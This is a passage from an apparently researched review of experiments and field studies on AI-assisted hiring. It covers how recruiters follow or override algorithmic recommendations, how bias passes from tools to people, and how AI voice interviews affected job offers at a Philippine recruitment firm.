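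The trust ratings from the 2022 experiment also suggest that few recruiters noticed the errors. Recruiters rated their trust in the algorithm's advice at an average of 6.6 out of 9 when it was correct and about 6.5 when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wrong recommendations lowered recruiters' accuracy more than right ones raised it. The published percentages imply that about 69% of recruiters chose the better resume when the algorithm recommended it, compared with 64% of those without advice. Across right and wrong recommendations, 56% of recruiters with an algorithm chose the better resume, eight percentage points fewer than without one, though this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the algorithm improved recruiters' choices overall, but the algorithm was right only about half the time, and firms would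 have no good reason to buy a tool that inaccurate.

Recruiters with more years in recruitment and more applications per vacancy were no less likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice and, if anything, were more likely to (p = 0.053). Recruiters who thought their own judgement was better than the algorithm's were also more likely to follow it, while conscientious recruiters were less likely. These results are exploratory, and each recruiter judged only one pair of resumes, so they are weak evidence that experience makes recruiters more likely to follow wrong advice.

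*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports many more decisions, but from online workers rather than recruiters. Each participant read eight short biographies with the names removed and tried to pick the four people in a particular profession, such as surgeons. The other four were in a similar profession, such as physicians. The biographies came from real web pages that stated each person's occupation, so the researchers knew the right answers.

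Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler "bag of words" model that uses the words but not their order, or from a program that picked at random. Participants knew only that the recommendations came from an AI and that they could ignore them. The table averages the results over six professions.

| Recommendations from | AI alone is right | People with the AI are right | Wrong recommendations that people accepted |
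|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 58% | – |
| Random picks | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% | 62% |
| Bag of words | 83% | 72% | 76% |

Both real models augmented people's performance, by about 8 and 14 percentage points. But there was no complementarity, because people did nearly 20 points worse with the neural network than it did alone, and 11 points worse with the bag-of-words model than it did alone. By the override rule, only about a fifth of the participants' overrides were right. With the neural network, they accepted roughly 9 wrong recommendations per 100 biographies and rejected 25 right ones, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance here too.

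The two real models were almost equally accurate, yet people accepted many more of the bag-of-words model's errors than of the other's. Peng and colleagues think people may find its simpler logic easier to follow. Its mistakes may also look more plausible, because a model that relies on words tends to pick a biography that contains the expected ones. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and it used models from 2019 that are far weaker than current ones. But if plausible errors are harder to catch, fluent language models could make the problem worse.

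Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux measured this with a group that saw no advice. For the biographies, we can work it out from how often unaided people agreed with each model.

| Participants | Would have made the AI's error anyway | Made it after seeing the wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| French recruiters | 36% | 55% |
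| Online workers, neural network | about 45% | 62% |
| Online workers, bag of words | about 46% | 76% |

The recommendation itself increased wrong choices by about 20 percentage points among the recruiters and by 17 to 30 points among the online workers. This effect is serious, but it is much smaller than the acceptance rates, because more than half of the people who followed a wrong recommendation would probably have made the wrong choice without it.

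### When the recommendation is biased

Bias in a tool's recommendations is harder to notice than outright errors, because each biased recommendation may look reasonable. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to a biased tool. The study recruited 528 Americans through the online panel Prolific and did not require recruiting experience. In each round, a participant read a job description and five resumes and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

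Four of the five candidates were about equally well qualified. Two of them were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All were men, and their names and memberships of student and cultural associations signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant therefore chose either two White candidates and one of the others, or one White candidate and two of the others.

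Each participant did one round without AI and then one with neutral recommendations, one with a moderate racial bias and one with an extreme bias. The researchers based the size of the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked resumes. In the extreme version, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the White candidates and how often people chose more of them, across 1,526 rounds.

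| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favour the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

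Without AI, people showed no significant racial preference. With a moderately biased AI, their choices were about as biased as its recommendations. With an extremely biased AI, they followed its recommendations about 85% to 90% of the time, whichever racial group it favored.

Participants with hiring experience were no better at resisting the bias than those without it. A low opinion of the AI didn't protect people much either. When the AI always favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without AI.

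Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people can't adequately identify and correct AI bias, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the AI didn't choose worse ones, and using its advice to break a tie was a sensible way to finish in four minutes. Each participant also saw only one shortlist with a moderate bias and one with an extreme bias, which is hardly enough to reveal a tendency. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed a biased tool when it recommended someone worse.

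Still, the result should worry employers who count on human review to remove bias. Recruiters often choose between candidates of similar quality, and slightly biased recommendations in those choices add up to a biased workforce. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with any single recommendation will accept them all and leave the bias in place.

Some participants may have noticed bias when it matched common stereotypes. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, an extreme bias of this kind (favouring White men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones) changed choices by only about 4 percentage points, while an equally extreme bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs replicating. If it holds, recruiters are poorly prepared for current language models, which aren't always biased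 in the expected direction. For instance, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *BiasLab* that all ten models they tested favoured female managers and older workers.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which many employers use in bias training. It measures how quickly a person pairs, for example, White faces with words about high status. Participants who took the test before screening chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13 percentage points more often than those who took it afterwards, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The estimate also pools rounds with biased AI, neutral AI and no AI, so it can't show that the test helped people notice the AI's bias rather than changing their choices in general.

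Peng and colleagues measured bias differently, as the gap between how often people correctly identified men and how often they correctly identified women. The bag-of-words model correctly identified male surgeons 16 percentage points more often than female ones, and people who used it had the same gap. The neural network had a gap of 7 points in favour of men, but people who used it had a gap of only 3 points, which could be chance.

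The match between the bag-of-words model and its users on surgeons may be partly a coincidence, although the researchers use it as their main illustration of bias passing from the AI to people. People who saw random recommendations also found male surgeons 13 points more often, even though the random program had no real preference for men. The paralegal task gives a clearer sign of influence. People alone favoured women by 9 points, the bag-of-words model by 23 and the two together by 15, about what one would expect if people sometimes followed the model.

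### When recruiters also search for themselves

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have reduced an AI's bias. To fill an employer's vacancy, they search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit the job. Since 2023, an AI has first given them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that the recruiters handled over 27 months. The recruiters looked at the AI's list for 37,070 of these and skipped it for the other 21,695.

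The study measures gender balance with a ratio:

Balance = share of available women whom recruiters contacted ÷ share of available men whom they contacted

Suppose that 10,000 women and 10,000 men have CVs online, and recruiters contact 320 of the women and 400 of the men. That is 3.2% of the women and 4% of the men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.8. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter, and a lower ratio means that women were less likely to. American regulators use 0.8 as a rough warning threshold.

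| Who chose the candidates | Balance |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if Jobindex had simply contacted its top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list first | 0.854 |
| – the people they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – the people they then found by searching | 0.876 |

Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for themselves contacted more gender-balanced groups than either recruiters without AI or the AI alone. This resembles complementarity, and the study is unusual in comparing all three. But it measures gender balance, not the quality of the candidates.

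The comparison with recruiters who skipped the list is weak because recruiters chose when to skip it. According to Kaya and Bogers, they often based this choice on how difficult the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in. The ratio differed greatly by industry (0.37 for jobs in telecommunications and 3.19 for jobs in hairdressing), so the average could differ simply because recruiters checked the list more for some kinds of job than for others.

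The AI's own lists suggest that this happened. For vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top recommendations had a balance of 0.710. The overall average implies a figure of about 0.68 for the vacancies where they didn't look. The checked vacancies were therefore already more balanced by about 0.03 before recruiters chose anyone, and the gap between the two groups of recruiters was only slightly larger, at 0.041. It is therefore doubtful whether looking at the AI's list made recruiters' choices any more balanced. The paper's text gives the gap between the recruiter groups as 0.063, which doesn't match its own averages.

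The comparison with the AI alone is more reliable. For the same 37,070 vacancies, the AI's top recommendations had a balance of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted had a balance of 0.854. Even the candidates they took from the AI's list were more balanced than its top recommendations. Unlike most of Wilson and colleagues' participants, these recruiters didn't just pass on the AI's preferences.

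They probably didn't notice the bias either, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suspect the algorithm learned its bias toward men from a time when recruiters could still see those details. If so, recruiters who now judge by skills and experience would tend to reduce that bias without knowing it exists. The lists also became more balanced as recruiters narrowed them. The ratio was 0.734 for candidates they saw in the results, 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

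The ratio is also limited because it compares the contacted candidates with everyone in the database, not with the people qualified for each job. If Jobindex handles many vacancies for electricians and few for nurses, the ratio will fall below 1 even if recruiters treat every qualified person equally. A more balanced list is therefore not necessarily fairer.

Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs. About 15% of the contacted candidates replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest didn't answer. Vacancies with more balanced lists got very slightly more positive replies, so balance didn't seem to put candidates off. Zhao and Wei also list a companion paper by the same authors, *Analyzing the effects of a human-in-the-loop candidate recommendation algorithm at Jobindex* (2026), on the tool's broader effects.

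### When AI prepares what the recruiter reads

In all these studies, people could tell which part was the AI's recommendation. Recruiters who use generative AI often can't tell so easily. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used it (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Nearly all felt they were in charge, and one called herself "the deciding factor". They described the AI as a filter or a note-taker that handled minor tasks.

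Recruiters described working days in which AI turned conversations with hiring managers into job requirements, wrote the interview questions and drew up the scoring guides. After an interview, it summarised what the candidate had said, and recruiters often passed the summary to the hiring manager. One recruiter said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants her AI agent had approved, yet she felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had told the agent what to do.

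Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions. Suppose an AI summary leaves out the three years an accountant spent running a payroll department, and a recruiter who reads it carefully rejects her for lack of payroll experience. The AI made no recommendation, so a study that counted overrides would record an independent human decision, even though the AI's omission determined it.

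Many of the recruiters also distrusted applications that looked too polished, because candidates use AI too. Several relied on instinct or on whether someone would fit the company's culture, which they saw as the part of the job that AI can't do. They may be right, but a feeling about cultural fit won't reveal that a summary left something out, and it can add its own biases.

The interviews show how recruiters see their work, but not how often AI misled them. The researchers didn't check any summaries against transcripts or compare anyone's decisions with and without AI, so the study can't show whether recruiters working with AI choose better than recruiters alone or AI alone. The sample is also small and selective. The researchers contacted 560 people who used generative AI in hiring, but only 19 took part, and three more came through personal contacts. Recruiters who check everything may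 be more common than these interviews suggest.

### What recruiters had a chance to notice

The studies disagree less once we consider what information participants had. A recruiter can catch a wrong recommendation only if she sees something that contradicts it. The recruiters in Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's study had such evidence, but it was subtle enough that more than a third chose the worse resume when they had no advice. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had none, because the qualified candidates were equally good. A recruiter who reads only an AI-written summary may not see the evidence either, because the summary may omit it.

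The strength of a bias also affects whether recruiters notice it, but mostly over many decisions. Wilson and colleagues' moderately biased AI favoured White candidates in 74% of its shortlists for high-status jobs. A recruiter would need to tally about 32 such shortlists of equally good candidates to have an 80% chance of telling this tool from a fair one. Few recruiters keep tallies, and real candidates are rarely so evenly matched. An employer with records of thousands of decisions can find a moderate bias much more easily than a recruiter who reviews them one at a time.

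The Danish recruiters may have differed from the American online workers because they did more of the work themselves. The online workers chose from five resumes in four minutes, with the AI's assessment of each already provided. The Danish recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy and could search for people the AI hadn't recommended, which particularly helps to avoid missing good candidates. But they were also professionals, they couldn't see candidates' names, and they used a different kind of AI. None of these studies varied only the amount of independent work, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

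## When recruiters reject good advice

Dell'Acqua's recruiters often rejected good recommendations, but they weren't filling real jobs. The best evidence from real hiring comes from firms that introduced a job test and let their recruiters ignore the results.

### Fifteen firms and a traffic-light test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The paper calls these recruiters "managers", but the test's supplier called them recruiters, and they generally didn't supervise the people they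 hired.

Different locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 25% longer. This is evidence of augmentation, because recruiters chose both groups but had test ratings for only one. No firm required its recruiters to hire strictly by the ratings, so the study doesn't directly show how well the test would have done alone.

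The researchers then measured how often each of 445 recruiters went against the test. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went unhired, then divided the recruiter's total by the largest number possible. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. She made eight exceptions, because she passed over eight greens for the yellow. The most she could have made is 30, by hiring three yellows and passing over ten greens for each. Her exception rate is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%. The average rate across recruiters was 22%.

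Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points), her hires stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even when compared with her colleagues' hires at the same location. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from adopting the test.

### Telling knowledge from bias

A recruiter might make many exceptions because she knows a lot about her applicants, or because she has poor judgement. To separate the two, Hoffman and colleagues describe what a recruiter gets out of a hire as

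U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the applicant's value to the firm and b is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression of talent. The weight k measures her bias. She sees b exactly but has only a noisy impression of a, which is more precise if she is well informed.

In this model, recruiters make more exceptions if they are better informed or more biased, so the number of exceptions alone can't reveal the cause. But better information improves the average hire, while bias makes it worse. If recruiters differed only in how much they knew, those who made the most exceptions would have the best hires. Their hires were actually worse, so at least some of their exceptions must have come from bias or mistakes. It doesn't follow that every exception was wrong, or that recruiters who made few exceptions would have done better with none.

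Another check comes closer to measuring how accurate the overrides were. Recruiters sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired the same person in a later month. Those greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. Greens and yellows passed over for reds stayed 14% and 12% longer than those reds. These comparisons include only the passed-over applicants whom the firm eventually hired, who may have been better than those it never hired.

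The data's main weakness is that they don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the recruiter then hires a yellow applicant, she appears to have overruled the test when she followed it. The result held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this misreading is less likely, though several green applicants could still have refused.

### What staying in a job measures

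How long people stayed was a sensible measure of hiring success for these firms, because the median hire left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. But a poor worker may stay because nobody else will hire her, and an excellent one may leave for a better job.

A recruiter might reasonably overrule the test to hire someone who would leave sooner but work better. Hoffman and colleagues checked for this using output per hour, which they had for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Recruiters who overruled the test more often did not hire more productive people, and the margin of error leaves room for only a tiny benefit. But among those hired, people the test rated green weren't more productive than those it rated red. The test helped predict how long people would stay, and the study's case against overruling it rests mostly on that.

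The researchers also warn that limiting recruiters' freedom could demoralise them, and that recruiters' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The result therefore gives a firm hiring accountants a reason to check its own overrides, but not an estimate of how good those overrides are.

### The argument from private information

The usual defence of overrides is that recruiters know things the algorithm doesn't. To support the conclusion that overrides improve decisions, the argument needs four premises:

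1. The recruiter knows something about the candidate that the algorithm doesn't.
2. It bears on how well the candidate would do the job, strongly enough to outweigh the recommendation.
3. The recruiter can tell such cases apart from ordinary ones.
4. She overrides only in such cases.

A tool might give an accountant a low score because she has had three employers in two years. The recruiter knows that the company was sold twice and that all three names refer to the same job, so she overrides the score and advances the accountant. The recruiter might also override a man's low score because she enjoyed a ten-minute chat with him and thinks he is sharp.

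Each recruiter knows about something the tool has no record of, either the sales or the chat. Recruiters who talk to candidates and hiring managers will often have extra knowledge like this. Angelova and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helped the bail judges described earlier. They built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information on file. The 10% of judges who beat the original algorithm also beat the second one, so they were probably using something useful that wasn't in the file. The other judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, so what they added was mostly noise.

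The extra knowledge also has to be relevant to the job. Knowing that the company was sold clearly is, because the tool marked the accountant down for changing jobs when she hadn't. A pleasant chat is much weaker evidence, and Hoffman and colleagues cite research finding that interviewers are often overconfident in their ability to judge candidates. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones cared more about mental health, substance abuse and money, which plausibly affect whether someone comes to court. Some recruiters also doubt their own instincts. In interviews by Surati and colleagues, one recruiter said that their own bias affected all of their firm's hiring.

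A recruiter needs some idea of what the tool has already counted to recognise when she has something to add. In the accountant's case she can point to the exact error. Her impression from the chat is no such signal, because she forms an impression of everyone she phones. People in general seem to find it hard to tell when they have something to add. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

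The last premise, that the recruiter overrides the AI's advice only when she has good reason, probably fails most often. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people. A recruiter might similarly reject a strong candidate because the last person she hired from the same college quit.

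A recruiter with valuable knowledge can lose its benefit by rejecting good advice too often. Suppose she overrides the tool ten times based on facts it lacked and 30 times based on impressions, and is right nine times in each group. Only 18 of her 40 overrides are right, so if all mistakes are equally bad, the tool would have done better alone. If she had made only the ten fact-based overrides, she would have made eight more correct decisions than the tool alone.

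The argument therefore works for some people but not for most of those studied so far. The evidence that it works for anyone is also thin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful 10% were about six people.

### Algorithm aversion and its limits

People also reject advice for reasons unrelated to private information. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, three of which resembled hiring. Participants used MBA students' applications, which included test scores, work experience and interview ratings, to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions much more accurately. Its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the students' actual success, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts.

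In the first experiment, each of the 361 participants saw how well the model did on 15 applicants, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but seeing their own larger errors hardly affected their confidence in themselves.

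Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts rather than their own. The researchers suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people at risk of being replaced by one, which could include many recruiters. But the participants were mostly students making an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a recruiter can accept some recommendations and reject others.

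*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tracked how people responded to successive AI recommendations. The researchers identified cases where the AI contradicted something a participant felt almost sure of and the participant hardly changed their mind. On the task right after such a case, participants changed their estimate after seeing the AI's advice 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The AI's apparent mistake may have made them less willing to take its advice. But stubborn people also produce more of these cases, and the raw comparison can't separate the two explanations.

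Giving people some control makes them more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Among participants who had to use a model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use the model. That share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among those who could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model.

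In a later experiment in the same paper, how much people could adjust the model's forecasts made little difference to whether they chose to use it. A firm might therefore get recruiters to use a good tool by letting them move candidates up or down a few places. That doesn't mean their adjustments would improve the tool's rankings, and the researchers note that such adjustments often make forecasts worse.

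Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tries to reconcile this with the evidence of aversion. According to the meta-analysis, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the decision doesn't need a personal touch. Many recruiters believe hiring does need one, so they may be more averse than most people. But the French recruiters in the previous section followed an algorithm's wrong advice more than a human expert's, so a firm can't assume its recruiters are averse.

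### When someone is watching

People may also reject advice they trust because following it looks bad. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this on 450 American freelancers with experience in data work, not on recruiters. They sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "cat" or "truck". For each image, they chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to its answer.

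The freelancers knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that the scores would affect who was invited back at double the pay. Almog randomly varied whether the specialist would see only a freelancer's final accuracy or also how often the freelancer had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

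| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% of images | 26.2% of images |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Being watched lowered the freelancers' accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Those who were watched took slightly longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the freelancers didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The AI still helped both watched and unwatched freelancers a great deal, since their first answers were right only about 55% of the time. But the average freelancer in either group did worse than the AI alone.

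Telling freelancers that the specialist already knew of their good track record made no difference. They seem to have worried about looking unsure of their own judgement, with some reason. Almog later had 93 of the returning workers score other workers' profiles, with pay that depended on picking accurate workers. The scorers marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. People also relied less on the AI in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, a companion experiment with no job to win.

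Recruiters may react more strongly, because a recruiter who accepts every recommendation might seem unnecessary, or less strongly, because an employer that has paid for a tool might want them to follow it. It would take an experiment with recruiters to find out.

### A procedure for overrides

A firm can find out whether its recruiters' overrides help by recording them properly. The procedure below draws on these studies, but they didn't test it as a whole.

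When a recruiter overrides a recommendation, she picks a reason from a short fixed list and adds a sentence of detail, before anyone knows how the candidate turns out. The list should include "impression of the candidate", or recruiters who relied on an impression will choose a reason that sounds more respectable. It should also have a separate entry for candidates who withdrew or declined, so that the firm doesn't mistake a refused offer for an override, as could happen in Hoffman and colleagues' data.

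The log then stores the recommendation, the tool's version, the recruiter's decision, her reason and, later, the outcome. It should also record when a recruiter ignores the tool altogether, because a log of individual overrides would miss those vacancies. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters at Jobindex often ignored their tool in this way.

Every six months, say, the firm counts how many overrides were right, separately for each reason. Suppose it finds the following:

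| Reason | Example | Overrides | Right | Correct decisions gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the file | Three employers were one company, sold twice | 60 | 42 | +24 |
| Tool misread the file | It didn't recognise a foreign certificate | 40 | 26 | +12 |
| Impression of the candidate | He came across well on the phone | 100 | 35 | −30 |
| All | | 200 | 103 | +6 |

Overall, the overrides add only 6 correct decisions. If recruiters stopped overriding the tool based on impressions, the gain would rise to 36. The firm could also fix how the tool handles foreign certificates, so that recruiters no longer have to correct those decisions themselves.

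For this count, as in a pilot, the firm needs outcomes for rejected candidates too, which it can get from blind interviews. It also needs enough overrides to judge accuracy. If one recruiter gets 24 of 40 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be from 45% to 75%, so it's better to compare reasons for overriding across the whole team before comparing individuals. The number of overrides is a poor substitute for their accuracy, because Angelova and colleagues' best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often.

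The firm should also be careful about who sees the log. If the people who decide pay and promotion can see how often a recruiter agrees with the AI, she may start rejecting good advice to look independent, as the freelancers in Almog's study seem to have done. If every override requires a long form, she may accept bad advice to avoid the paperwork. It's probably best to keep the form to one line, show each recruiter her own results privately, and show her managers only the team's override accuracy.

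## AI that interviews candidates for a human decision

In most of the studies so far, an AI judged the candidates and the recruiter decided whether to accept its judgment. An AI can instead interview the candidates and leave the judging to the recruiter. Field experiments on this arrangement have produced some of the best results in AI-assisted hiring. They can show augmentation because they compare recruiters who work from AI interviews with recruiters who don't, but they can't show complementarity without a group in which the AI also makes the decision, and none of them has one.

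### An AI voice agent on the phone

Between March and June 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 13,557 of the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, 40,103 to one with an AI voice agent, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

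The agent combines speech recognition, a language model that generates its replies, and software that speaks them. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. The agent and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, from shift work and commuting to career goals, and both could ask follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

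| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they include the interviews in which the AI failed. In the AI group's interviews with transcripts, 5% of applicants refused to go on talking to a machine, and the agent broke down in another 7%.

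More offers don't necessarily mean better decisions, because recruiters might have lowered their standards. An applicant counts as suitable here if she would start the job and stay a month. Per 1,000 applicants, recruiters working from AI interviews made offers to 54 suitable people and 43 unsuitable ones, compared with 46 and 41 for recruiters who did their own interviews. By the method in the section on testing, that is about six fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants with AI interviews, with a margin of error of about six. This assumes that the interviewer didn't affect whether people wanted the job, which may not be quite true.

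The difference in retention arose because more people started work after AI interviews. Of those who started, 82% lasted a month in both groups. PSG could use the extra people because its clients always needed more staff, and its recruiters judged each applicant against a standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. A firm with only a few vacancies might gain much less.

One month is also a short time, though PSG measures success that way in a business with very high turnover. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive. So PSG got more workers without getting less productive ones, which is a benefit for such a firm. As Zhao and Wei note, the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post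 at PSG as chief AI economist.

### Where the extra offers came from

Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Jabarian and Henkel also measured features of applicants' speech that were associated with job offers after human interviews, such as a richer vocabulary and more back-and-forth. These features tended to be more common in AI interviews, while applicants' own questions, which were associated with fewer offers, were less common. This shows that the AI drew out what recruiters reward, but recruiters can reward the wrong things.

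In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's advantage "controlled variance". If forty recruiters hold interviews, some skip questions and others cut people off, so two equally good applicants can leave very different impressions. The AI asks everyone much the same questions but still responds to what each person says. The earlier finding that recruiters' scores depended on the time of day fits this explanation.

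There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that the AI cut off fewer applicants who seemed not to meet some requirement, such as living close enough. It ended about 7% of its interviews early for this reason, compared with about 25% for recruiters, so some people whom a recruiter would have cut off could finish, take the test and get an offer. Applicants in the AI group who took the test had slightly weaker English (3.15 out of 6, compared with 3.24), as one would expect if more weak candidates got that far.

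Recruiters also judged only their own interviews in the human group, whereas in the AI group they judged interviews they had taken no part in. A recruiter who wasn't in the interview may be less affected by an awkward start or a tiring afternoon. To separate this from the effect of the AI, PSG would have to let recruiters judge each other's interviews as well.

If either explanation is right, a firm could get some of the gain without AI, either by telling recruiters to finish their interviews or by having one recruiter ask the questions and another decide.

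### How recruiters used the AI's interviews

Recruiters rated interviews from 1 to 3. Among applicants who came to PSG's offices, the average rating was 2.01 after an AI interview and 1.90 after a human one. The AI interviews got more 2s and fewer 1s, but no more 3s, so they seem to have kept middling applicants from getting low ratings more than they helped recruiters find excellent ones.

Yet recruiters relied less on these ratings when they made offers. An applicant whose rating was one standard deviation higher was 10 percentage points more likely to get an offer after a human interview, and 7 points more likely after an AI interview. Recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the English test instead. They may have relied too little on the ratings, if the AI's interviews really were more informative, or they may have been sensibly cautious about a conversation they hadn't heard live. We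 can't tell which from the experiment, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

Recruiters also misjudged how well the AI would do. After the experiment, the firm asked 173 of them, including 133 who had already reviewed AI interviews, to guess the results. Only 15% expected the AI to lead to more offers, and 13% expected better retention. Most (61%) thought its interviews would be lower quality. A firm that asked its recruiters whether to buy this tool would probably have decided against it.

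The AI usually interviewed people sooner, but recruiters then took longer to review the results. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start work, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19. PSG's competitors recruit the same applicants, so PSG could lose some of them because of such a delay.

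The AI is also not always cheaper. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at low wages like those in the Philippines, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up. At the lowest price, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews, and at the highest price it never does. If a human interview costs $6.37, the AI pays for itself after 2,000 to 3,000 interviews. These estimates are rough, based partly on another vendor's public prices, and they exclude the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they didn't conduct.

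### What applicants chose

Among applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% picked the AI. They knew that a person would make the decision either way, so they were choosing only who would ask the questions, and the result may not contradict the surveys in which people objected to AI in hiring. The AI was also more convenient, since it could call at any time, including straight after the invitation. If someone didn't respond to the invitation, the AI phoned to explain the options, which may have led some people to choose it.

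Candidates interviewed by AI were about as happy with the process as those interviewed by a human. They found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0%). Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, so the discrimination result is based on a few dozen reports.

Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had lower test scores, by 0.23 points out of 6 in English and about 2 out of 100 in analytical skills. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled how a firm should use this information. In their model, if the firm ignores the choice, it hires more people but also more poor matches. If it treats the choice as a signal, it makes better hires, but weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

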